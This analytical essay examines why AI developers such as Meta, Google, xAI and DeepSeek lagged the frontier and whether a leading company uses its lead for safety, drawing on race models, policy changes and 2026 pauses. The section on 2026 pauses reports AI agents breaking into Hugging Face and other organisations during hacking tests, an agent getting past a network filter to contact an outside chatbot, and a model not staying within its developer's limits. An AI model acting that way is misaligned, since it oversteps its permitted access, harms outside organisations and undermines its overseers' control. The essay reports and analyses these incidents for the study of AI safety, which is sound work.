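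I find this only partly convincing. Zuckerberg made his remarks about products after the disappointing launch. On the same podcast he said Meta could easily tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top of Arena, and Meta had published the ranking of such a version at launch. A company indifferent to benchmarks would have had little reason to publish that ranking, or to replace its AI leadership a few months later.

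In May 2025, Meta split its generative AI staff into a products team and a unit for basic models, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). The next month it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Fortune (2026) reports that Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* describes TBD Lab, a group of about 100 selected researchers within that unit who work in a restricted area near Zuckerberg's office.

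The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher, and that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Muse Spark was weaker at long tasks and programming but led on a difficult health benchmark. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data, so different aims may explain some of the unevenness.

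Meta clearly improved, but it also had new people and more chips, so this is not a clean test of organisation. A better comparison comes from Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which says the company's new methods reach the same capability as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Developers in general were making compute about 3.5 to 5 times as effective each year. If that continued over the year between the two models, Meta's gain would include a factor of at least two to three that general progress doesn't explain. Meta may have stopped doing something badly, or its new researchers may have brought better methods from competitors.

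That factor depends on Meta's own measurement, made by training a series of small models and fitting a trend to them. It could also be too low, because Maverick learned partly from Behemoth's outputs. If Meta left out the compute for Behemoth, Maverick looks more efficient than it was.

Meta's new unit also built on earlier work. Ars Technica reports that an attempt to write completely new training code ran into difficulties and that Muse Spark reused some code and data from Llama 4, so the old infrastructure must have been at least partly usable. One senior recruit, Ruoming Pang, left for OpenAI after seven months. One former employee said Meta's leaders had set a low bar for Muse Spark, and some current and former staff doubted that Meta could take a leading position under Wang.

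Muse Spark's successor, Muse Wonder, makes those doubts harder to defend. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports that the stronger version scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Artificial Analysis had changed the index since April, so these scores are not comparable with Muse Spark's 52. According to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026), Meta's claims still needed outside testing. The index may also overstate the model's ability, as it seems to have done for some open models.

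More resources probably did help with this second step. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says the model was trained at Prometheus, the company's new gigawatt-scale site, and started from a larger base model. The stronger version did better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark predicted, given its score on the kinds of task Meta had trained it for. Meta attributes the difference to the larger base.

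In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalls committing $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before he had seen the new models. Meta (2026) expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. Such sums make it difficult to credit Meta's recovery to better management alone. By November Meta was also releasing cheap models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) claims that Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost, though the cost is Meta's own estimate.

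I think organisational failure best explains Llama 4's shortcomings. Meta stopped exploring new methods, then changed its plans late without anyone settling the disagreements. The lag that followed peaked at over 19 months by some measures, but it is weaker evidence of bad management. Much of it was the time a new team needed to produce its first model, which came about ten months after the Scale AI deal.

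Underinvestment is still a serious alternative explanation. Bosworth said that Meta had treated AI as only one of many bets, so the exploratory research may have stopped because senior managers would not fund it. Records of how Meta used its chips in 2024 would help to decide between the explanations. If exploratory work on language models received a large share of the chips and produced little, the research organisation was at fault. If it received almost none, the company had set its priorities badly, and reorganising the researchers would not have been enough.

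### Google

Google's lack of a public chatbot in 2022 is easier to explain than its weaker model in 2023. In 2017, eight of its researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. In April 2022, Google described PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Google also demonstrated a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but did not open it to the public. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year to found their own chatbot company.

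Google was reluctant to release a chatbot. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because people relied on it for correct answers and mistakes could do more harm to its reputation. This fear had some basis. When Google presented its chatbot Bard in February 2023, a factual error in the publicity helped cut the market value of its parent company, Alphabet, by about $100 billion in a day.

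Google was trying hard to catch up when it released PaLM 2 in May 2023, so reluctance does not explain why the model was 11.5 ECI points behind GPT-4. CNBC reported that PaLM 2 had 340 billion weights and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, nearly three times as much. Neither company has published the numbers, so the ratio could easily be wrong, but it suggests that Google used less compute than OpenAI despite having more chips.

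One plausible reason is that Google's AI work was split between two teams. Google Brain, based mainly in California, had built PaLM. DeepMind, based in London, had trained its own large language models and a chatbot called Sparrow. The two groups had separate leaders and competed for researchers and chips. In April 2023, Google merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, said that combining the talent and computing power in one team would speed up progress.

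Google's results improved after the merger. The first joint model, Gemini, came out in December 2023, and a new version in May 2024 moved Google from about seven months behind the frontier trend to slightly ahead of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top ECI score in March 2025, 23 months after the merger, and Gemini 3 Pro took it again that November.

But Google also used much more compute to train its models. A rough outside estimate for the largest version of the first Gemini is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times the figure for PaLM 2. The merger may have made such a run possible by ending the competition for chips, but Google might have paid for it without a merger after ChatGPT alarmed its executives. As with the American Navy's Tenth Fleet, the reorganization and the added resources came too close together to separate their effects.

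OpenAI's earlier start could explain much of the gap, even if Google's structure was not at fault. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT prompted Google's urgent response. Even a united organisation would have needed many months from that point to plan and train an equivalent model.

Separating these explanations requires knowing how Google divided its chips in 2021 and 2022 and whether either group asked for a run the size of GPT-4. If one group asked and was refused because the other needed the chips, that would be good evidence that the division mattered. If nobody asked, Google probably misjudged how much a larger model would achieve. Google's internal scores for its unreleased models from 2022 would also show how far behind it was before it began to hurry.

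Google may have more research compute than any competitor, yet between the merger and September 2026 it held the top ECI score for only 39 days. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that Google, like Meta, mainly used AI to improve products that already made money. Google also has good reason to prefer models that are cheap to run, because it has to answer billions of searches.

Google's shortfall may be small, however. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first place with GPT-5.4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in April. In October, Gemini 4 Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra and five points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Estimates of Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips range from a third to two thirds, so it is unclear whether its resources should have kept it at the top for longer.

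### xAI

xAI looks wasteful if one considers its largest training runs, but not if one considers all the chips it had. The company started in 2023 and by September 2024 had a cluster of 100,000 H100s near Memphis, which it built in about four months. It used the cluster to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, and an enlarged version of it for Grok 4, released that July. Neither model took the top ECI score, although Grok 4 was only about a month behind the trend.

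Epoch AI says in passing that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are "probably" inefficient for their size, but gives no calculation to support this. Its published estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times its low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an eightfold advantage should be worth about 15 months. Grok 4 came out a little over four months after GPT-4.5, so on these figures it should have been far ahead of every other model.

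Both figures are uncertain. The Grok 4 figure depends partly on xAI's own statements about how much more training each model received than the last. The upper estimate for GPT-4.5 is also 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that estimate is right, xAI had no advantage in training compute, and most of the apparent waste disappears.

xAI may also have used Grok 4's compute less productively. The company said that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, as for pre-training. Other developers at the time seem to have used a much smaller share for this. Nobody yet knew how quickly the returns from reinforcement learning would diminish, and if they diminished quickly, the model would look inefficient even if xAI had carried out every step competently.

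For a few weeks in July 2025, xAI was nearly level with the frontier. Its age and compute alone would have suggested a rank of last or close to last among the five large American developers. It was the youngest of them, and at the end of 2025 it had the least total compute, with little more than a third of OpenAI's chips.

The two views are compatible if xAI used large runs to make up for a lack of experience. Older developers had spent years running small experiments to learn which methods work. A new company with plenty of money could skip some of this work and train a less refined model for longer. It would use more FLOP to reach the same result, but would reach it sooner. This might have been a sensible use of chips for a company that wanted to catch up quickly.

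A harsher explanation is that xAI never developed a research organisation that could improve its methods. By February 2026, when SpaceX took over the company, half of its twelve founders had left. The following month, Elon Musk wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He had a motive to blame the earlier structure, since he was replacing many of the people in it, but owners seldom criticise their own companies in this way.

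Later events are also consistent with this explanation. The capacity of the Colossus sites more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but by September xAI had still never held the top ECI score. xAI was renting much of that capacity to Anthropic, so the number of chips it could use for its own models may have grown very little. If it had kept them all, its failure to reach the top score would be strong evidence of poor conversion.

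On present evidence, I would call xAI a fast follower that relied on large training runs, but I have little confidence in any figure for its inefficiency. Knowing how many weights Grok 4 has and how many tokens it was trained on would settle whether the run was really so large. Judging the organisation would require knowing why xAI rented out its chips. If its researchers had experiments waiting, the rental was a financial decision that held them back. If they had no good use for the chips, the harsher explanation is probably right.

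### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that achieved a lot with limited resources. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions made for China. This was roughly a tenth of OpenAI's stock. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released that month, was about four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model on several tests.

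The comparison of training compute also gives a factor of ten, but half of it is a guess. These are the figures for R1 and the larger models discussed here:

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of R1 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1 | Mostly the published weights and tokens of its base model |
| o1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10 | Epoch AI's guess that o1 took little more than GPT-4o |
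| Llama 4 Behemoth | at least 5 × 10²⁵ | 13 | Weights and tokens disclosed by Meta |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 16 | Low-precision estimate |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 125 | Estimate that relies partly on statements by xAI |

If o1's true compute were three times higher or lower than estimated, R1 would have used between a thirtieth and a third as much. The comparison with Meta is much more reliable, because Meta and DeepSeek both disclosed the size of their models. In early 2025, Meta trained a model with about 13 times the compute of R1 and then decided not to release it, while losing its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek.

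Even if the factor of ten is right, it exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek released V3, R1's base model, seven months later. At the usual rate of progress, seven months of better methods would make compute about 2 to 2.6 times as effective. That leaves a factor of four or five. R1 was also about three ECI points weaker than o1.

Some of the remainder may have come from other developers' models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In its *Nature* paper on R1 that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained text written by OpenAI's models. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much this helped. Every developer that trained on recent web pages used some text of this kind, so it would not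 by itself give DeepSeek an advantage.

The timing also helped. Epoch AI notes that developers were then working out how to train reasoning models, and that this improved efficiency far more than most innovations do. A follower that learned the method within months could make a large jump before the leaders had applied it at the scale their chips allowed. After that, the follower's shortage of compute would matter more.

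DeepSeek's later releases fit this prediction. The ECI gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one nearly tripled between February and December 2025, and DeepSeek had the best Chinese model on both dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was over eight months behind on the ECI, whereas R1 had been within about two months of the trend. V4 Pro was much closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, so the size of the decline is uncertain. By summer 2026, Moonshot AI had the best Chinese model.

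DeepSeek could have declined without becoming worse at research, because it drew attention for an exceptional result, and developers picked out that way usually look more ordinary later. Limited access to compute is probably also part of the reason. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

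The evidence therefore favours the view that DeepSeek was a skilled developer short of compute, and that R1 was an unusually good result released at a favourable time. The main competing explanation is that DeepSeek depended more on other companies' outputs than it has admitted, and that its lag grew as the leaders made copying harder. A full list of its training data would help to test this, as would a large increase in its supply of good chips. If DeepSeek then returned to within two months of the frontier on private benchmarks, while American developers kept their best models out of its reach, a shortage of compute had probably held it back.

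## Whether a lead produces safety

People who want a careful company to be ahead usually expect it to use the lead to make AI safer. That expectation has four premises:

- The leader knows roughly how large its lead is.
- It is willing to spend some of the lead on safety.
- The time it spends makes its models safer.
- The benefit arrives before followers catch up, or it reaches their models too.

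All four have to hold. Six months of safety research achieve nothing if the research fails, and little if a careless follower releases an equally capable model soon afterwards.

### Knowing the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety a lead can produce. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

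Every team gets a payoff of 0 in a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e is 0.6, and both know that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the follower has to make up the difference of 0.3, so it can win only with a safety just below 0.2. Winning would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake. But if the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could win with almost 0.3, while losing would be worth only 0.24, so it would cut its precautions and take the lead.

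In general, the follower stays behind as long as the leader's safety is at most

capability gap / e,

up to the maximum of 1. In the example, a gap of 0.3 buys a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and a gap of 0.6 would buy complete safety. More competitors make the gap smaller. If teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

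Real companies do not know the gap exactly. Suppose the follower does know it and can also see how careful the leader is. If the leader thinks the gap is 0.2 when it is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.33, though it could have chosen 0.5 without being overtaken. If it thinks the gap is 0.3 when it is 0.2, it chooses 0.5, and the follower overtakes it with a safety level just below 0.3.

Underestimating the lead therefore lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 50% to 33%. Overestimating it lowers the chance only from 33% to 30%, but the leader then loses the race. A company that mainly wants to win has a reason to assume its lead is small, even if that assumption is worse for everyone else.

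In this model, whether better information about rivals makes everyone safer depends on the circumstances. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams that draw their capabilities at random between 0 and μ. When μ is high, ability matters more than cutting corners. The percentages are the probability of disaster.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
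|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team takes few risks because it expects to win. If both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take risks when they find they are close in capability. But a team that finds it is far ahead can take fewer risks, which is why public information is safer in the first row.

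Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the probability that the first one wins is

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and k₁ and k₂ are the two scores. The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

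In the plotted case, which has high enmity, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Nobody knows the value of m for AI. If a lead of a few points on a benchmark index matters little, companies could probably reduce risk by proving their leads to one another. If they believe that the first to automate AI research will win everything, the same disclosures could make close rivals less careful.

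Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe how a wrong belief about a rival can speed up an arms race. In the late 1950s the United States Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959, so the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40.

Secrecy looks worse when firms can react to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. If either firm exceeds that level, both are in danger. When disaster is likely enough, the firms can keep to a safe pace. This is harder if each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, presumably because each learns too late that the other has sped up. The teams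 in the earlier model choose their safety only once, so they cannot notice a breach and respond.

All three models assume that safety work slows development. This is true of a long pause but less true of work that makes an agent follow instructions reliably, because customers also pay for that reliability. The models show how knowing about a lead could change a company's choices, but they cannot show how careful real companies are.

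The companies probably know less than the best-informed teams in these models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public AI models scored within one point of each other on the ECI. Each company had also held back AI models that the other could not test.

### Policies that depend on a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, connects leads with restraint. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

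The first version of this commitment allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. It argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

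That condition would rarely have held on public scores. When version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic was slightly behind OpenAI on the ECI, and the lead it took in June was smaller than the error in the scores. Anthropic can also consider its unreleased models, but then outsiders cannot check whether the condition holds.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company will not follow. They also point out that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger expensive measures or a pause.

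Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free under the new policy to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. But the policy no longer obliges it to pause, so its willingness to give up lead time has to be judged by its actions.

### Why a leader might not slow down

A company that speeds up keeps the commercial advantage but bears only part of the extra risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out what this could mean for three competing companies. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

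The 18-month figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition to make the model reproduce it. The result therefore describes the incentives in such a race and does not predict how fast real companies will go. Gan points out that the voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord.

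*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on how people behave when they are ahead. In the experiment, 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

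The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made players more careful and whether players who disliked risk chose safety more often. They found no significant effect of either. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it.

The estimates for the effect of position are weak. When both players had just chosen safety, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was smaller and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The effect also seems to have reversed for players who had just made an unsafe choice. Adding the published coefficients gives an increase of about 19% per step of lead in their odds of choosing unsafely again, if the opponent had played safe.

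A lead may therefore make careful players more careful without deterring risk-takers. Winners also made more unsafe choices on average than losers, because unsafe choices moved players forward faster. Some leaders in a real race may likewise be ahead because they took more risks. But the players risked only their own payoff in a short game, which is quite different from a company deciding whether to endanger everyone.

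### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

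Anthropic's pause followed a similar discovery. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests the company had misconfigured. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

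On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the wider pause to this event, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

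OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

An incident or a worrying test preceded each of these decisions, and explains the timing better than any change in the companies' relative positions. OpenAI paused in August, when it was slightly behind Anthropic on public scores, and again in mid-September, when it was about two ECI points ahead.

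A lead may still have made it easier to pause. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra in August, so it may have believed it was ahead even though it did not lead on public scores. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by observing how a company well behind the frontier responds to a similar incident, or by reading what executives wrote about competitors when they decided to pause.

Anthropic's latest decision looks more like a planned use of time. On 30 November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

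Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend on developers' choices, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's model had led the Artificial Analysis index in October, so the decision would fit the idea that a leader has time to wait. It would fit equally well with a delayed response to the summer's incidents, which involved the same kind of danger.

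*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company can still use the new model internally and train its successor, so the pause does not necessarily reduce its private lead.

The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, though they may have risen for other reasons. At the frontier's recent pace, a six-week delay corresponds to 1.6 ECI points. The delay shows that Anthropic will wait for a particular set of safeguards, but it is only weak evidence that the company would stop development for the six or nine months that some plans assume.

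### What the extra time could buy

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan treats this as the central unknown, because time is useful only if researchers can use it to develop protections. His scenario can at least show how much depends on that productivity.

The scenario measures danger by the hazard, the chance per month that a disaster happens if it hasn't happened yet. Safety research lowers the hazard of all later models. Suppose a company pauses and moves the half of its compute that went to capability research into safety, on top of the 5% it already used there. On Gan's assumptions, each month of this lowers the later hazard by about 17%, so that after t months it is

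original hazard × e^(−0.186 × t).

If research is half as productive, the 0.186 becomes 0.093. The later hazard, as a share of what it would have been without the pause, is then:

| Length of pause | Gan's assumed productivity | Half that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 76% |
| 6 months | 33% | 57% |
| 12 months | 11% | 33% |

Halving the productivity has the same effect as halving the length of the pause, so a company that knew exactly how long its lead was would still not know how much safety it could gain. Gan chose the productivity to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which thinks that regulation based on outside risk assessments could reduce the probability of disaster from 75% to about 40%. The table therefore converts one group's judgement into monthly figures and adds no new evidence.

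It also makes the favourable assumptions that what researchers learn from the current model will apply to later, stronger ones, and that the model will not cause a disaster while the company is studying it. The older argument for a lead of more than a year assumed that some of the early discoveries would force a redesign. If that happened, much of the knowledge might not carry over.

Some goals may be out of reach even with a fairly long lead. In one of Gan's examples, a regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard below roughly 1% all the way to AI that surpasses human scientists, so the company has to cut its final model's hazard by a factor of 57. That takes about 17 months if all its compute goes to safety research. If the research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, but the company has only 30 (18 months of development at full speed plus a year of delay).

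AI could improve these figures by doing some of the safety research. Gan cites Amodei's argument that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Plan C postpones its pause for this reason. But research postponed until better models exist cannot protect anyone from the models that companies build and use in the meantime. Faster research also helps only if people can tell which results to trust, and a misaligned model might not evaluate its successor reliably.

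### How to recognise a safer developer

If time does make models safer, some measurement should eventually show it. Incident counts are hard to interpret because they also rise with the number of agents a company runs, what those agents can do, how well the company monitors them and how much it discloses. A company can therefore report fewer incidents because it has stopped looking for them, even if its models are no safer.

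Tests compare models under similar conditions, but a weak test can make a model look harmless when a user who tries harder could get it to do more. In a review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step.

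Anthropic later set itself a more specific goal. It wanted an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons safeguards.

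This result counts as evidence because the comparison could have failed. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome. Finding more weaknesses makes a product safer only if the company fixes them.

The share of compute or staff that a company devotes to safety is a measure of effort, and it depends partly on how "safety" is defined. Teaching a model to follow instructions can count as safety research or as product development, so two companies doing the same work could report quite different shares. Returns to safety effort may diminish. Gan's scenario also assumes that a company that quadruples its safety compute learns only 1.5 times as fast.

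Outside ratings mean that companies don't grade themselves, but raters mostly see what companies choose to publish. A company with better documents may therefore get a higher rating than one with better practices. Williams and Freund describe the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months as a step forward, though Anthropic still decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a model was highly capable and Anthropic had redacted a significant part of the report. Since April 2026, a trust that oversees Anthropic has also been able to request one.

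A company's record of following its own rules is hard to compare over time, because the rules change. Anthropic used to have two thresholds for models that automate AI research, and at the lower one it had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of its policy has a single, higher threshold and does not require this explanation. Anthropic could therefore go from breaking its rules to complying with them without making its models any safer.

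The most convincing evidence would combine several of these measures. If independent testers found that each new model from one company broke its limits less often on the same private tasks, even as its capability rose, and other companies' results did not improve, the company had probably made progress on safety. Attributing that progress to the company's lead would also require evidence that it spent the extra time on the work that produced the improvement.

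### Why the incidents do not settle the matter

The incidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had shared the top of the ECI since December 2025. That alone does not show that being ahead makes a developer careless.

A company can have more incidents than another without being less careful. Suppose two companies take equal care, but one runs ten times as many hours of agent work, and its agents are twice as likely to succeed when they attempt a break-in. That company will have about twenty times as many successful break-ins. To infer carelessness, one would need to compare incidents per hour of similar work, with models of similar capability and equally good detection.

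Developers differed greatly in their exposure. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and roughly 700 of them took part. A developer that runs no such tests, or whose agents are not good enough to break in, could not have had the same incident, however careless it was. Developers of open-weight models also see little of what happens after people download their models, so they have fewer incidents to report.

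OpenAI's isolation of its agents failed, and Anthropic misconfigured its tests, so both companies probably could have prevented harm with better precautions. Being ahead could have contributed if they were rushing to stay there. Companies that take more risks may also be more likely to get ahead, as in the experiment. Evidence from two companies over one summer is not enough to choose between these explanations.

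### Whether the benefit reaches others

A leader that makes its model safer protects people from that model, but not necessarily from the next company's. In Gan's simulation of two countries, the results depend heavily on whether the protection extends to other models. If both countries race, the probability of disaster is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research while the follower continues, the probability falls to 29%, only slightly worse than the 27% when both pause.

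These results assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its development, for example because it uses its AI to protect the world. Gan also simulated a 24-month pause by both countries, which gives a 7% probability of disaster under the same assumption. If each country instead remains dangerous until it completes its own development, the probability is 79%, almost the same as in a race.

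The 7% and 79% figures come from Gan's illustrative inputs and are not forecasts, but the difference between them shows how much a plan can depend on what a leader does after it arrives. A leader that makes its own AI safe and then waits for others to do the same helps much less than one that can protect the others or persuade them to use its methods.

A follower that is far behind may not be dangerous for some time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Until then, most of the risk depends on the leader's precautions. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the risk depends on the loser's conduct as well as the winner's, because each side then bears the full burden of its precautions and gets only part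 of the benefit.

Safety practices can spread from one developer to another, just as capabilities do. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, though copying a policy document is easier than copying the work behind it. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on these frameworks. Anthropic has also promised a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same. But other companies could cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as a reason to weaken their own commitments.

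Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far of a developer using a lead to protect people from other developers' models. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave the model to a restricted group so that they could find and repair software flaws before equally capable models were widely available. Attackers cannot exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use, so this benefit does not depend on how other developers behave.

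Disclosures of serious software flaws rose to about 1,500 in June 2026. This fits what Anthropic hoped for, but it does not show how much Mythos Preview contributed, since other models could also find flaws by then. Disclosing a flaw also does not protect users until they install the corrected version, and before then it may help attackers.

The lead over the next closed model was short, about three to eight weeks. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, and on 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview's results in cybersecurity. Anthropic had the model for some time before METR tested it, so its private lead may have been longer.

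Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws at a rate of 100 a week, and each fix takes eight weeks to develop and install. If attackers get an equally good model after eight weeks, users will have fixed none of the flaws by then. If attackers get it after 13 weeks, users will have fixed 500, and after 18 weeks, all of them. A head start shorter than the repair time still helps, because the repairs finish sooner than they otherwise would, but every flaw stays open for a while after attackers get the model.

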